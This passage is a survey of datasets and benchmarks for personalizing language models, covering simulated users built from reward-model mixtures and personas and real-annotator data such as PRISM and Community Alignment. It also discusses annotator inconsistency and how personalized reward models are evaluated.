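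Conflict between users is more visible in the preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both responses to the same question, the preferred one for the given system message and the rejected one for a different system message. Both can be good answers, so a reward model can't identify the preferred one by general quality alone. However, a response is likely to repeat the wording of the system message it was written for, and the reward model can rely on that overlap instead. Lee, Park and colleagues saw their reward model favor responses that paraphrased the system message, and they prevented this by training it further on ordinary helpfulness data.

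Nine people reviewed the test set and judged 70% of its 945 reference answers to be good. Another 24% answered the question but did not follow the system message, and 6% were poor. That makes about 280 flawed answers, but the team removed only 24 entries, so more than 250 of the remaining 921 have a reference answer that a reviewer had faulted. The language-model judge is given that answer marked as worth the full 5 points.

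### Users as mixtures of reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) represents preferences as numerical weights rather than written descriptions. Its dataset contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

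Reward models usually agree when one response is clearly worse, since they learned from that kind of comparison. Zollo and colleagues expected them to disagree when comparing eight good responses, and their method relies on that disagreement to represent different tastes.

In a smaller example with two reward models, suppose response 1 scores 1.0 under the first and 0.0 under the second, while response 2 scores 0.3 and 0.9.

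| User's weights | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | Response 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Response 2 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Response 2 |

Users who give the first reward model a weight above 0.5625 prefer response 1, and those who give it less prefer response 2. As with any weighted sum, the result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the first model's scores were ten times as large, the user in the last row would switch to response 1, which would score 2.0 against 1.32 for response 2.

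All ten reward models are meant to predict how highly people will rate a response, so these weights don't represent priorities among distinct goals, as weights on helpfulness and harmlessness do. A user with a weight of 0.8 on one model shares that model's scoring tendencies, including its errors, and the user's preferences can't be stated in plain words.

Zollo and colleagues found that most of their 1,000 simulated users favored responses with educational value and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees. The users had no uniform preference about length or bullet points. They disagreed more about responses to prompts with words such as "imagine" or "poem" than to prompts that began with "who" or "when", which probably call for more factual answers. Noise in the reward models alone would not easily explain why disagreement rises on subjective prompts.

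Zollo and colleagues create a population of simulated users by drawing each user's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter, α, controls how evenly the weight is spread across the models. At α = 0.01, nearly every user has the preferences of a single reward model. As α grows, the weights even out and users' preferences converge on the average of the ten models. Most of their experiments use α = 0.05.

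Researchers still use this recipe, with variations. *PAFO* (2026) draws 100 users from ten reward models and gives each user 20 samples. Dong and colleagues treat each of eight reward models as one user, without mixing them.

### Are persona prompts too uniform?

A more common way to simulate a person is a persona prompt, which describes someone and asks a language model which response that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues argue that this makes simulated users too similar. They took 500 descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters, and had one reward model score the eight responses from each character's point of view.

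The characters mostly agreed. A single response won a majority of their votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the mixed reward models. At least five of the eight responses received at least one vote on roughly 30% of prompts for the characters and 60% for the mixed reward models.

Zollo and colleagues say in their abstract that persona prompts give homogeneous preferences "relative to humans", but this experiment compared the personas with their own simulated users, not with people. The comparison was also uneven. One reward model produced the votes for all 500 personas, so its biases affected every vote, while the other users drew on ten models. There were also 1,000 of those users, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one who prefers an unpopular response. The difference in size could inflate the 60% figure, but it wouldn't explain the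 difference in majorities.

A separate test compared the simulated users with people on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that Americans had already answered. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two groups' answer distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population. For 59 of 60 demographic groups, they also matched people's answers more closely than the language models in the original OpinionQA study did.

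This is encouraging, but the test did not include persona prompts, so it can't show that they do worse. A high score may also not require much insight into people. Ada, one of the small early GPT-3 models, scored about 0.82 for many groups, while the more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. Choosing among survey answers is also a different task from choosing among chatbot responses.

Psychological questionnaires provide better evidence about personas. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compares several persona collections with human results and finds persistent mismatches. On one questionnaire, the distance from the human distribution was 0.42 for personas that the researchers had selected to match human data on other measures, and between 0.48 and 0.99 for three other collections. Personas can therefore misrepresent a population, and careful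 selection helps, but the effect on preferences between responses still has to be inferred.

### Personas from the census

For *PERSONA*, a testbed for models that serve people with different values, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) sought a realistic population by using anonymized individual records from the American Community Survey, which keep each respondent's age, job and other details together. Ordinary census tables give totals, such as the number of people over 65 or the number of nurses, but show little about how these attributes combine. Drawing each attribute separately could therefore produce implausible people, such as a 19-year-old retired surgeon.

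Survey records contain no personality data, and the researchers had found it hard to generate personal quirks by rule. They instead chose several categories for each persona and had GPT-4 complete an open-ended profile. Each persona thus combines demographics from real people's survey data with traits that GPT-4 generated as plausible for such a person.

Castricato and colleagues compared the finished personas with the US census. This comparison can check whether the mix of ages and occupations is realistic, but not whether a persona would choose the same response as a real person with the same details. GPT-4 generated any differences between personas that share an age, a job and a town.

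Many studies don't take even this much care over the population. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used synthetic personas, found that 27 targeted an unspecified "general population" and only 22 explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative. The problem was still open in September 2026. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods have no principled way to choose a persona's attributes or their values. Their system looks up published social science findings on how demographics, attitudes and outcomes are related, and samples personas from them.

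### Preferences assigned to Reddit replies

AlignX, introduced in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with over 1.3 million examples. About 93% come from Reddit and the rest from PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. People wrote the Reddit posts and replies, but the researchers constructed the preferences.

The pipeline starts from a list of 90 dimensions drawn from theories of personality and human needs, research on alignment and recommender systems, and the interest tags on social media sites. On each dimension, a user can want more, want less or have no preference. A language model rates how strongly each reply to a Reddit post shows each of the 90 qualities. The pipeline then groups similar replies, takes two from different groups, and labels one as preferred without input from Reddit users. If the chosen reply is more direct than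 the other, for example, the simulated user is assigned a preference for directness.

Next, the pipeline builds a user who would agree with the label. It searches the rest of the data for 16 replies that resemble the preferred one and uses them as the user's past writing. It also finds 16 other preference pairs that show the same preference and uses them as the user's past choices. Finally, a language model compares the two original replies and describes someone who would choose the preferred one. An example may include one, two or all three of these, and they must agree with the label on at least one dimension.

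In an example from Li and colleagues, a parent writes that their 10-year-old daughter has ADHD and several learning disabilities, struggles at school and loves theater. One reply suggests building on her strengths and finding educational support. The other tells the parent to get professional help "instead of expecting miracles from strangers on the internet". The imagined user is a young executive, low in agreeableness, who values efficiency and once mocked another parent's potty-training story. Li and colleagues treat the harsh reply as correct for this user and present GPT-4o's choice of the kind one as a failure to personalize.

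GPT-4o may have been right. Many people who write sarcastic comments to strangers would still hope for kindness when they ask about their own child. AlignX uses how someone writes as evidence of what they want to read, which is a reasonable guess for technical detail or reading level but a weaker one for warmth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently on Reddit than with a chatbot, but they expect the underlying preferences to show up in both.

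They report that models trained on AlignX predicted preferences more accurately on four benchmarks, by 17% on average, so the patterns in the data can be learned and carry over to other tests. Given only two past interactions, however, their model was 54% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing between two replies. These results also can't show whether the executive would have picked the harsh reply, because the executive is not a real person.

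### The case for simulated users

The most practical argument for simulating users is the number of judgments needed. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues give a model access to 10,000 earlier users with 50 prompts each, to see whether it can learn about a new user from similar people. That requires 500,000 judgments, each a choice of the best and worst of eight responses. At one minute each, this would take a person more than 8,000 hours, and a researcher who wanted to try a different population would have to start again. Zollo and colleagues accept that feedback from a diverse group of people is the gold standard, but consider it impractical to collect throughout a method's development.

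Simulated users also have known preferences, because the designer sets their weights. A researcher can therefore check a method's estimate of a user's preferences and tell whether the method estimated them wrongly or failed to act on a correct estimate. The ten reward models can also score responses generated after the dataset's release, whereas real annotators are no longer available to do so.

Whether scores can be repeated depends on how users are simulated. Anyone with the same ten reward models and the same weights will get the same scores years later. Zollo and colleagues avoided GPT-4 as a judge partly because its owner can change it without notice. Scores on Multifaceted are less repeatable. Lee, Park and colleagues scored responses with GPT-4 Turbo, while Luo and colleagues used other judges, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

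Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. Few people need software to distinguish 120 dog breeds, but methods that improved on that task also improved on useful ones. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because ImageNet has photographs of real dogs, while nobody has checked that a mixture of ten reward models resembles any real person's taste in answers.

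### The case against them

Simulated users are usually more consistent than people. Dong and colleagues point out that people give less stable answers when they don't care much about a subject or when the options are nearly the same. They doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 on the scale that survey researchers use, while synthetic datasets have perfect consistency by construction. This is strictly true of PersonalLLM, which computes each label from a sum. GPT-4 might label the same P-Soups pair differently on a second try, but the dataset keeps only one label.

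Perfectly consistent simulated users make learning preferences look easier than it is. If a real user picks the response they like less in one comparison out of ten, through haste or a passing mood, even a reward model that represented their tastes exactly would match only 90% of the labels. The effect is worse when there is little data. If a method learns about a user from five comparisons, the chance that all five labels are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, compared with 100% in a perfectly consistent simulation.

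Designers could fix this fairly easily with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. In the example with two reward models, the first user preferred response 1 by 0.80 to 0.42, so under the formula that user would choose it about 59% of the time instead of always. Designers would still need to estimate how noisy people's choices are, which requires data from people who judged the same pair twice.

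The amount of conflict is harder to correct because conflict is the main thing these benchmarks are supposed to contain. P-Soups uses preferences written as opposites, so nearly every pair in it divides the users. Zollo and colleagues can raise or lower disagreement by changing α. Li and colleagues pair replies from different groups, which favors sharp contrasts over the small differences that people often face.

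These choices largely determine how useful personalization appears. If a reward model gives two users the same scores and they disagree on every pair, its accuracy can't exceed 50%, because it can be right for only one of them each time. A method that tells the users apart could gain 50 points. If they disagree on one pair in ten, the same model can reach 95%, leaving only 5 points to gain. Dong and colleagues saw this pattern, with large gains from personalization on P-Soups and small ones on TL;DR, where human annotators supplied the labels. A large gain on P-Soups is therefore good evidence that a method can separate users who disagree, but it gives little indication of how many real users would notice the difference.

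Using one model for most steps also risks circularity. GPT-4 Turbo wrote Multifaceted's preferences and reference answers and also scored the responses. If it represents what experts or beginners want too narrowly, a model with the same bias will score well. To guard against this, Lee, Park and colleagues had people compare Janus's answers with those of other models, and these raters also tended to favor Janus. The raters were Korean undergraduates using the same written criteria, though, so they could confirm that the answers met the criteria but not that the criteria matched anyone's actual preferences.

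Developing a method on simulated users and then testing it on people is a sensible compromise. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does both. When language models simulated the users, the method needed only five samples from a new user to beat an ordinary reward model. With real users, its personalized answers won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers. The second result is more persuasive because those people were expressing their own preferences. But the two experiments measure different things, so they can't show how much of the advantage in simulation carried over to people.

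## Datasets of real people who disagree

An anonymous annotator ID on each label is enough for researchers to compare one person's choices with another's and see who disagrees with whom. The public HH-RLHF data has no annotator IDs, so researchers can't tell whether two conflicting labels came from the same crowdworker or from different ones. Datasets with IDs differ mainly in how much each person judged and whether several people judged the same responses.

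### One participant's record in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Quotas brought the UK and US groups close to census proportions for age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and the full sample leans White, Western and educated.

Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values in their own words and wrote a short "constitution" saying how an AI should behave. They also used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity.

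Participants then had six live conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial where they live. They wrote their own opening prompts and saw replies from up to four models, out of a pool of 21. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message, and participants rated both. Afterwards, they rated possible reasons for their choice and wrote a comment on the whole conversation.

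The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, or about 46 ratings per person. Unlike preference pairs, ratings show how far apart two replies are. If a participant gives four replies 90, 85, 30 and 10, the first two are nearly tied. A researcher can turn those four ratings into six preference pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because one careless rating affects three of them.

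The ratings suggest that no single model suits everyone. In the US sample, participants shown the most popular model alongside three randomly chosen others would pick it only 45% of the time.

### What 19 comparisons can show

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count each set of replies to one message as a comparison. By that count, the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, but only about six were between different models. The others were between two replies from the same model, which tend to be more alike.

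A participant who picks the more cautious reply in 13 of 19 comparisons may not actually prefer caution. Someone indifferent to it would pick the cautious reply at least 13 times about one time in twelve, so among 1,500 indifferent participants, more than 100 would seem cautious by luck. Over 67 comparisons, the same proportion would be 46 cautious choices, and an indifferent participant would make 46 or more less than once in 500 times. A personalized model also has to learn about many qualities besides caution, from prompts on half a dozen unrelated subjects.

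Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators, and a later experiment gives them some support. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants about two years later. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another that also learned a separate setting for each person. Participants saw one reply from each of four models without knowing which was which. They chose the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0%, and a model with a description of the user in its prompt in 17.7%.

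Most of the benefit therefore came from human feedback in general. Individual tuning may have added little because there was too little data per person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. If people returned to subjects they had asked about before, the pooled model could already have learned what people who raise those subjects tend to like.

Collecting more labels from each person may not be enough to predict their opinions well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that existing algorithms better predict opinions of texts for annotators who agree more with others. The number of labels a person gave had no statistically significant benefit. The link with agreement is a correlation, but it makes sense because a model can learn about a conventional person from everyone else's labels. Those labels don't help it predict the opinions of an unusual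 person, who stands to gain most from personalization.

### The busiest annotators in TL;DR

Reddit TL;DR has far fewer annotators and far more judgments from each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports 53 annotators for the 92,900 training comparisons and 63 for the 86,100 test comparisons. Forty annotators appear in both sets.

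Personalization studies often use only a few of a dataset's annotators. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) keeps the five most active annotators and 5,373 comparisons from each, or 26,865 in all. Dong and colleagues follow this paper and also use the top five. Their table lists 179,000 samples beside the five users, but that number equals the total for all annotators in both splits, so the five probably gave far fewer.

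With thousands of labels per person, researchers can train and properly test a separate reward model for each annotator. But the selection drops 48 of the 53 training annotators, including any with unusual tastes who did less work. People who judge thousands of summaries for one employer also practice applying that employer's standard, which may make them more alike than ordinary readers. Dong and colleagues' finding that personalization helps little on TL;DR may therefore reflect these five people more than readers in general. A method that succeeds with 5,373 labels from a person could also fail with PRISM's 19 comparisons.

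Shashidhar and colleagues studied a wider group, sorting 21 annotators into two clusters by their learned preferences and training a reward model for each. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. Guessing would get 50%, so all three models had learned very little, and the comparison is weak evidence that annotators in the two clusters have different preferences.

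### Responses chosen to expose differences in values

People can show a preference only if the responses they choose from differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues imagine users who write "I'm struggling with a loss". Some would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply. If every candidate response is secular, the labels can't distinguish these two groups.

To see how common this problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses selected to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models nearly all leaned toward secular and self-expression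 values, a range that covered only 41% of people's positions.

Researchers usually get candidate responses by sampling a model repeatedly. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival one. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely.

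The Community Alignment dataset was built with this technique. In each conversation, annotators first chose among three responses written to differ and one ordinary response from Meta's Llama model. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's written explanation of the choice.

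In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues still call it the largest open multilingual preference dataset. PRISM-X followed in May and is smaller, with about 67,800 judgments.

Because the responses are meant to differ in values, Community Alignment probably contains more disagreement than people would show over a chatbot's usual answers. It better indicates how people would divide if models offered them a real choice. Unlike the labels in P-Soups, though, these are people's own choices, so the data would show it if nearly everyone had liked the same response.

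### Did they disagree, or did someone slip?

When two people rate replies to different prompts, their ratings don't directly show whether they disagree. One may prefer a blunt reply about taxes and the other a gentle reply about grief, but they might have made the same choices if they had both rated both prompts. This is usually the case in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did find groups of nearly identical prompts, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious people, and preferences still differed within such groups.

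Even then, the participants were usually rating different replies. If the software draws four models at random from 21, two people who ask the same question will share two or more models only about 15% of the time. The same model may also word its answer differently for each of them. Community Alignment avoids both problems for 2,582 prompts by having at least ten annotators choose from the same set of responses. Zhang and colleagues say no earlier dataset of general preferences had this kind of overlap.

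When two annotators disagree about a pair of answers, their labels don't show why. One of them might have chosen differently on another day, and checking that requires the same person to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the repeated comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

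Suppose everyone has a fixed preference on each pair but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. A person judging a pair twice would then give the same label in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The same holds for two people with identical preferences, so they would appear to disagree on 32% of pairs without any real conflict. The ten participants could also answer "about the same", so some of their changes weakened a preference rather than reversing it.

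People can be inconsistent within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same best model 68.8% of the time. For a simulated user, 68.8% is therefore a fairer target than 100%. When GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the same conversations, it matched the person's first choice 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

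Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the causes of such inconsistency. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, in which a participant sent the same prompt again and got the same reply from the same model. They took 44 repeats in which the participant's ratings differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
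|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A stock reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or a similar error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

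These causes are guesses based on the content, since nobody asked the participants. For instance, the stock greeting may have scored 10 because a better greeting appeared beside it. The 44 cases were also inconsistent by definition, so the table can't show how often PRISM ratings are unreliable.

Removing inconsistent annotators can remove a point of view as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency and lower ratings may be linked partly because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

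Few datasets allow these checks. Dong and colleagues' table has a question mark for the consistency of TL;DR annotators. The memory study included planned repeats, but 75 comparisons from ten people are too few to estimate label noise in a dataset as large as Community Alignment.

### Preferences two years later

Some contradictions are real changes of mind, and *PRISM-X* is unusual in covering a long enough period to look for them. Between late 2023 and September 2025, the share of returning participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Kirk, Liu and colleagues showed each returning participant their own constitution from 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited it, mostly in small ways. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

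This suggests that broad preferences are fairly stable. However, it's easy to agree with one's own earlier words, so asking people to write a new constitution before they saw the old one would have been a harder test. Someone can also keep wanting honesty and clarity in general while changing their mind about which answers they like.

### Changed preferences and new requests in AlpsBench

Researchers can also use chat logs to follow a person over time. For *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 2,500 dialogues of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 listed what each dialogue revealed about the user, including tastes the user had only implied. Human annotators then checked the lists.

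One of the benchmark's four tasks deals with changed preferences. The model receives the existing list and a new dialogue, and must keep, add or modify entries. For example, if a user listed as vegetarian mentions eating fish, the model should modify that entry instead of adding a contradictory one. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of correct entries that it found. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.78. Xiao and colleagues conclude that updating remains unsolved, but two human annotators reached only 0.84 when compared with each other, so the best models may be close to the limit of what this test can measure.

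The WildChat conversations are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues in which preferences change, fitting each to an assigned type of update, and people verified them. The task therefore tests whether a model can spot a change that was deliberately written into a dialogue. It doesn't measure how often real users change their minds or whether they mention it. It also treats the newer statement as a replacement for the older one, although Yang and colleagues' work on conflicting memories showed that both can be true in different contexts.

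AlpsBench also tests whether a model uses the right parts of a user's history for a new request. In some cases, the model has to follow a lasting rule the user has set, such as a subject to leave out. In others, the history is misleading. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a middle-aged professional who once played a student in a role-play now wants help with a résumé, and the model should ignore the student's details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84% of these role-play cases, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 30%. Adding a memory system called EverMemOS to GPT-4.1-mini raised its score for using personal facts from 41% to 72%, but lowered its role-play score from 26% to 17%.

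A language-model judge decided whether each response passed, and the original WildChat users never saw the responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own queries. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with nine stored facts about the person and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with the stored facts 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time. They rated the rest about the same. When the model was told to use personal details wherever it could, people preferred the answer without stored facts 49.3% of the time and the one with them 34.6% of the time.

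One reason may be that an old preference doesn't always suit a new request. Someone who once asked for explanations aimed at their profession may now want a general overview. The researchers selected pairs in which the stored facts had changed the answer substantially, so these facts may matter less in everyday use. Still, a model could score well on AlpsBench for following an inferred preference when the user would have preferred the plain answer.

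### Surveys of values

Value surveys largely avoid the overlap problem, because many people answer the same fixed questions. In OpinionQA, for instance, two Americans who pick different options on the same question about a social issue disagree about that issue. But the survey records only their views on the issue, not what they want from a chatbot that discusses it. A person with firm views on abortion might want an answer that supports those views, a neutral summary, or the best case for the other side.

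PRISM's survey suggests that people differ in how much they want an AI to reflect their own values. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average for reflecting their own values was 54, and the answers ranged widely. A model that correctly infers users' opinions and repeats them back would therefore please some and annoy others.

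MVPBench, now called *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), combines features of a value survey and a preference dataset. It uses PRISM feedback to create 23,763 test items covering 74 countries or regions, each with value labels, a personalized question and contrasting reference answers. This gives far more test material than the original ratings, and people checked the items on a large scale. Checkers can confirm that an answer fits a set of values, but only the PRISM participant could say whether they would have chosen it.

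*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) uses people's own writing instead. It records 100 people in conversation with AI characters over five days and tests whether a model can predict each person's replies on the last day from the first four days. The replies come from real people, but they show how someone writes rather than what they like to read, and a person who types in fragments may still want answers in full sentences.

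## Testing whether a reward model knows what one user wants

Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record which response each person preferred, so researchers can use them to test a reward model. The model scores two responses to the same prompt, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the user's preferred response higher.

In the personalized version of this test, the model also gets some information about the user, such as the user's earlier preference pairs in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026). High accuracy doesn't prove that a model used this information, because a model that ignores the user will also do well if most people prefer the same response. A benchmark therefore needs pairs where general quality doesn't determine which response the user prefers. Some researchers look for such pairs in real conversations, and others write their own.

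### Filtering real conversations

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, introduced PersonalRewardBench. They built it from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They applied three filters:

- They dropped users with fewer than five preference pairs, which removed over 12,000 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users.
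- GPT-4o-mini removed pairs on which reasonable people would not disagree, such as answers to a request to sort seven numbers. It matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
- Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs on which all five agreed, because the choice was either too obvious or probably a mistaken or hostile vote.

| After the filter for | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
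|---|---|---|
| Five or more pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Possible disagreement | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Disagreement among judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The last filter measures disagreement among models, which is only a rough guide to disagreement among people. Five models may disagree because two answers are equally good, and they may agree on a question of taste. The filter removed, for example, a request for films like the video game Factorio.

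Half of the users are reserved for testing. The model gets the first 70% of each test user's pairs and predicts the user's choice on the rest. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so for that user the model learns from about five choices and predicts two.

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model write a persona from the user's past choices and add some of those choices as examples. With Llama 3.3 70B, the accuracies were as follows.

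| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| The same judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, no user information | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with persona and examples | 72.2% | 63.4% |

Information about the user helped the judge but made almost no difference to the fine-tuned reward model, which was far more accurate. The fine-tuned model also beat three existing personalized methods, the best of which reached 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, which gave it an advantage. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five models used in the last filter, which removed many of the pairs that were easy for it. *P-GenRM* (2026) later reported 65.6% and 61.6%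 with a better way of writing personas, but both scores are still below those of the fine-tuned model without user information.

The filters therefore left many pairs that a model can predict from what people on these sites generally like. Ryan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on such data, where it exists, before adding any personalization.

### Personal criteria from the asker's own post

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote new pairs for *Personalized RewardBench* instead of searching for suitable existing ones. The benchmark is separate from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. Its questions and users come from *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark for personalized answers to open questions.

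*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) took its questions from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each post has a title, which usually asks the question, and a body, which explains the person's situation and what they want to know. The answering model sees only the title and the person's earlier posts, which serve as a profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted the personal criteria from the hidden body, with about five per question in the test set. Salemi and Zamani also used language models to remove factual questions and posts with too little detail.

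The language model Qwen2.5-32B grades an answer by giving it 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The final score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

People checked the criteria for 100 questions against the original posts and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. This confirms that Gemini read the posts accurately, but not that the askers would have preferred answers that met the criteria, because nobody asked them. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the original asker is the most reliable judge and that people may leave out things they want. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also argues that the user concerned should ideally be the judge, and reports only moderate agreement even among trained annotators. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), the apparent value of personalization depended strongly on whether the evaluator knew the user.

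Salemi and Zamani also tested whether the profiles help. These are average scores for two of the models they tried.

| What the model received | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.327 | 0.468 |
| Question and another user's posts | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| Question and the asker's posts | 0.400 | 0.471 |
| Question, the asker's posts and predicted criteria | 0.457 | 0.534 |

The score falls when the model is given another user's posts, and this is taken as evidence that the profiles are specific to each person. But those posts are mostly about other subjects, and irrelevant text could lower the score by distracting the model. The asker's own posts barely helped GPT-4o-mini, although they clearly helped Gemma.

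A separate language model, the planner, predicts the criteria from the question and the asker's posts. It was trained on thousands of other LaMP-QA questions. Using the planner gave the best results with both models.

### One answer that meets the criteria and one that avoids them

Ma and colleagues used all 2,830 test questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. For each question, they retrieved that user's ten most relevant earlier posts. A language model then used those posts to write two answers of up to 100 words each. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the user's personal criteria as things the user expects. The prompt for the rejected answer listed the same criteria as things the user does not expect and told the model to avoid them.

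One example is titled "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and its criteria include communication with the supervisor, a comparison of the proposed methods and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of method. The rejected answer recommends moving the research toward topics the student finds exciting. Both answers mention details from the student's earlier posts.

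Five people divided up the pairs and rated every answer from 1 to 5. When a rater flagged an answer, the researchers regenerated it using the written criticism. They regenerated at least one answer in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The ratings below list the chosen answer before the rejected one.

| Domain | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
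| Arts | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in meeting the user's needs. The gap on personal criteria is by far the largest, at more than three points, but the rejected answers also score 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on general quality in all nine comparisons. Part of this difference in general quality may be a halo effect, in which raters who saw an answer miss the personal criteria marked it down on everything else, but part is probably real, because an answer that avoids what the asker wanted to know is usually less helpful.

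### What the reward models scored

Most reward models can't take a profile as input, so Ma and colleagues normally gave them only the question and the two answers. They tested 17 existing models this way, including these six.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
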